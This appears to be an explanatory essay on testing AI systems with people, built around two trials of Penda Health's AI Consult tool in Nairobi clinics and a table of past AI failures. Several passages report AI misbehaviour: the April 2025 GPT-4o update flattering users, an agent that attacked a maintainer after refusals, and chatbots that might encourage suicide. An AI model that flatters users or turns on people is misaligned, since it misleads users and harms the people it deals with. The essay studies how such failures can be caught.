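A field trial follows people doing their ordinary work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran one in early 2025 with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits from the trial.

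Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing, and she makes every final decision. The software also ran in the background for officers who didn't see its signals, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have received.

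A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the notes of officers with the tool.

| Type of error | Fall in first month | Fall in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
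| Treatment | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% fall, this implies the doctors found treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool and 49 with it.

Penda made many changes to get this result. It had first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the treatment and would have had to take it back. It added the green signal because officers were waiting in case an alert was still coming. During the first month, staff who watched officers at work found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, a problem earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers rewrote the software to reply in under three seconds on average.

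Officers were also leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda appointed an enthusiast at each clinic to help colleagues, coached officers individually, and showed them how they compared with one another. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who could not see the alerts.

The tool ran on GPT-4o throughout, so a test of the model alone would have missed these changes. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. For treatment errors, the plausible range was a 3% rise to an 11% fall in the first month, and a 7% to 18% fall later.

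An officer whose manager counts her unresolved alerts also has a reason to write whatever turns them green. The doctors' independent ratings suggest that care did improve, but perhaps by less than an automated judge would report. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% in the doctors' ratings and by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's review of the notes. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may rate notes more highly when they were written with another model's help.

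The doctors also judged only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. They also spent more time on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. In calls eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors, so independent confirmation is important.

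### What a second trial added

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an almost identical version of AI Consult between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time nobody offered officers extra incentives to use the tool. The main measure was whether treatment failed within 14 days.

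It failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients in the group with the tool and only 401 of the others.

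The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A standard formula shows how many patients a trial needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, *n* is about 10,800 in each group, or more than 21,000 patients in all. The number needed would be higher still, because patients seen by the same officer tend to have similar results. The trial was therefore too small to determine whether the tool has a benefit of this size, though its results make a large benefit unlikely.

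Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly with the tool. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. The lack of incentives may help explain why officers often didn't follow the advice fully. It can't fully explain why patients did not clearly benefit, because the first study had incentives and found no clear benefit either.

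A 14-day measure can also miss help that matters later. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. One story cannot establish a general benefit, but if the defect had gone untreated, it might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks. The favourable finding from Kenya is that clinicians did better work, but it has not been proven that their patients got better.

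### Release in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small group, watches for problems and expands only if it finds none serious enough to stop the release. It has to decide beforehand which signs to look for, which of them would require a halt, and who has the authority to order one. Penda did much of this when it gave AI Consult to half its officers, tracked the alerts and reviewed every safety report from staff.

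Rare harms can go unnoticed in the early stages. Suppose a system seriously harms one user in 20,000. With 1,000 users, there is a 5% chance that anyone has been harmed. With 100,000, the chance is over 99%, but by then the system has probably harmed about five people. If one in ten of them reports it, the chance that the company has received any report is about 39%.

Reports also capture only the most noticeable problems. Penda received 12 safety reports during its first trial, or one for every 3,300 visits, while reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits they checked. Patients often cannot tell when their care was poor. Of those who had received inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicine. Relying on customer loyalty could therefore mislead a clinic into prescribing more. OpenAI's A/B test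 of the April 2025 update had a similar flaw, since users approved of replies that flattered them.

### Which method would have caught which problem

The entries below are judgments, not findings. They assume that a competent evaluator used the method before general release, and hindsight probably makes them too generous.

| Case | Asking first | Scripted or simulated users | Controlled study | Field trial | Staged release |
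|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-spending score | Likely: staff know that some ill patients get less care | Unlikely: there is no conversation | Unlikely: participants would see the same score | Possible, if it measures illness in patients not selected | Unlikely: patients don't know they missed an offer |
| A-level grades | Possible: Ofqual already knew of many errors | Unlikely: there is no conversation | Possible, if teachers rank past students | Likely, in a year with exams | Unlikely: everyone needed grades at once |
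| Epic sepsis model | Likely: doctors know when they order cultures | Unlikely: there is no conversation | Possible: nurses could answer mock alerts | Likely: it would count alerts and late scores | Likely, if wards record both |
| Thai eye screening | Likely, if evaluators visit clinics | Unlikely: stored images are already usable | Unlikely: a laboratory has good light | Likely: nurses take the photographs | Likely: delays appear at the first clinics |
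| Robert Williams's arrest | Likely: detectives could describe the lineup | Unlikely: the errors are human | Likely, if the culprit is absent from some searches | Possible, if someone checks each match | Unlikely: few false arrests come to light |
| Medical chatbots | Possible: doctors know patients omit symptoms | Possible, but simulated patients did too well | Likely: this is how researchers found it | Likely, but slowly | Unlikely: logs rarely show the true illness |
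| GPT-4o update | Likely: OpenAI already knew about sycophancy | Likely, if the test scores flattery | Likely, if it measures more than approval | Possible: it depends on the measure | Possible: the A/B test missed it |
| ChatGPT and people in distress | Likely: clinicians know that warning signs build up | Likely for unsafe replies, not for their effects | Unlikely: ethics rules out the riskiest conditions | Possible, with clinicians on hand | Possible, if reviewers follow whole conversations |
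| Tay | Possible: Microsoft expected some abuse | Possible, if simulated users attack together | Unlikely, if participants work separately | Likely, on Twitter itself | Likely, though some users would see the insults |
| Petrol pricing software | Possible, if someone represents drivers | Possible, in a simulated market | Unlikely: the effect needs real or simulated rivals | Likely, but only if whole towns adopt it | Unlikely: margins don't rise for a lone adopter |
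| Agent that attacked a maintainer | Possible: maintainers could predict refusals | Likely, with many simulated refusals | Possible, with volunteer maintainers | Possible, but the behaviour may be rare | Possible, if operators read the agent's posts |

Staged release works worst when the people harmed cannot tell that they have been harmed, such as a patient who never learns that she might have been given a nurse, or a driver who pays three cents too much per litre. Asking first works well, but it would only have raised the right question, which does not guarantee a test. OpenAI, for example, knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it.

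### Cost, delay and ethics

Companies can reasonably decide that a field trial for every update is too expensive. But expense is a poor reason to skip human studies altogether, because a company with millions of users can afford several experiments the size of Oxford's. Rare outcomes are harder to study. Agweyu and colleagues report that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths, and they decided not to extend the trial.

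Delay is harder to avoid. The second Kenyan trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025 and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, by which time much newer models were available. But some of Penda's findings don't depend on the model. For example, even good advice comes too late if the patient has already left for the pharmacy.

Results from one setting may not hold in another. Penda had already used simpler software and other improvements to raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% before it used a language model. A weaker clinic might gain more because it makes more errors, or less because nobody there has time to coach staff. The cheapest response is to repeat the interviews at each new site and check whether it has the conditions that made the tool work.

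Ethics sets a firmer limit on these tests, because nobody should assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Schwartz and Waters propose substituting safer tasks for dangerous ones, but this brings back the problem of proxies, since a chatbot that handles a mild disappointment well may not cope with a crisis. Researchers can use simulated users in tests that would be too dangerous for volunteers, and can at least check the simulations against real people in low-risk conversations.

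Withholding a tool can be risky too. In Penda's first trial, AI Consult raised several red alerts calling for closer examination of a young adult with chest pain, but the officer could not see them, and the patient died. In the group where officers could see the tool's advice, an infant with low oxygen died. The tool had recommended oxygen for the infant, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the recommendation. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. A research team that logs such warnings should decide before the trial whether someone will read them in time to step in.

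### What the rules require

Few rules require tests that involve people. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and lending tools, to monitor them in use and report serious incidents. It allows but does not require testing in real-world conditions before release. In the United States, developers' participation in the ARIA research programme is voluntary. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing, but neither requires testing.

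Company policies go further on paper. OpenAI has promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, and it now runs tests with simulated users in distress. But OpenAI wrote these rules itself and decides what counts as passing. It released GPT-5.3 Instant even though the model had scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests.

A careful trial can face more outside scrutiny than an ordinary release. An ethics committee, Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency and Nairobi County all approved Penda and OpenAI's study of AI Consult. By contrast, OpenAI ran a routine A/B test of the April 2025 update on its users and decided internally to launch it.
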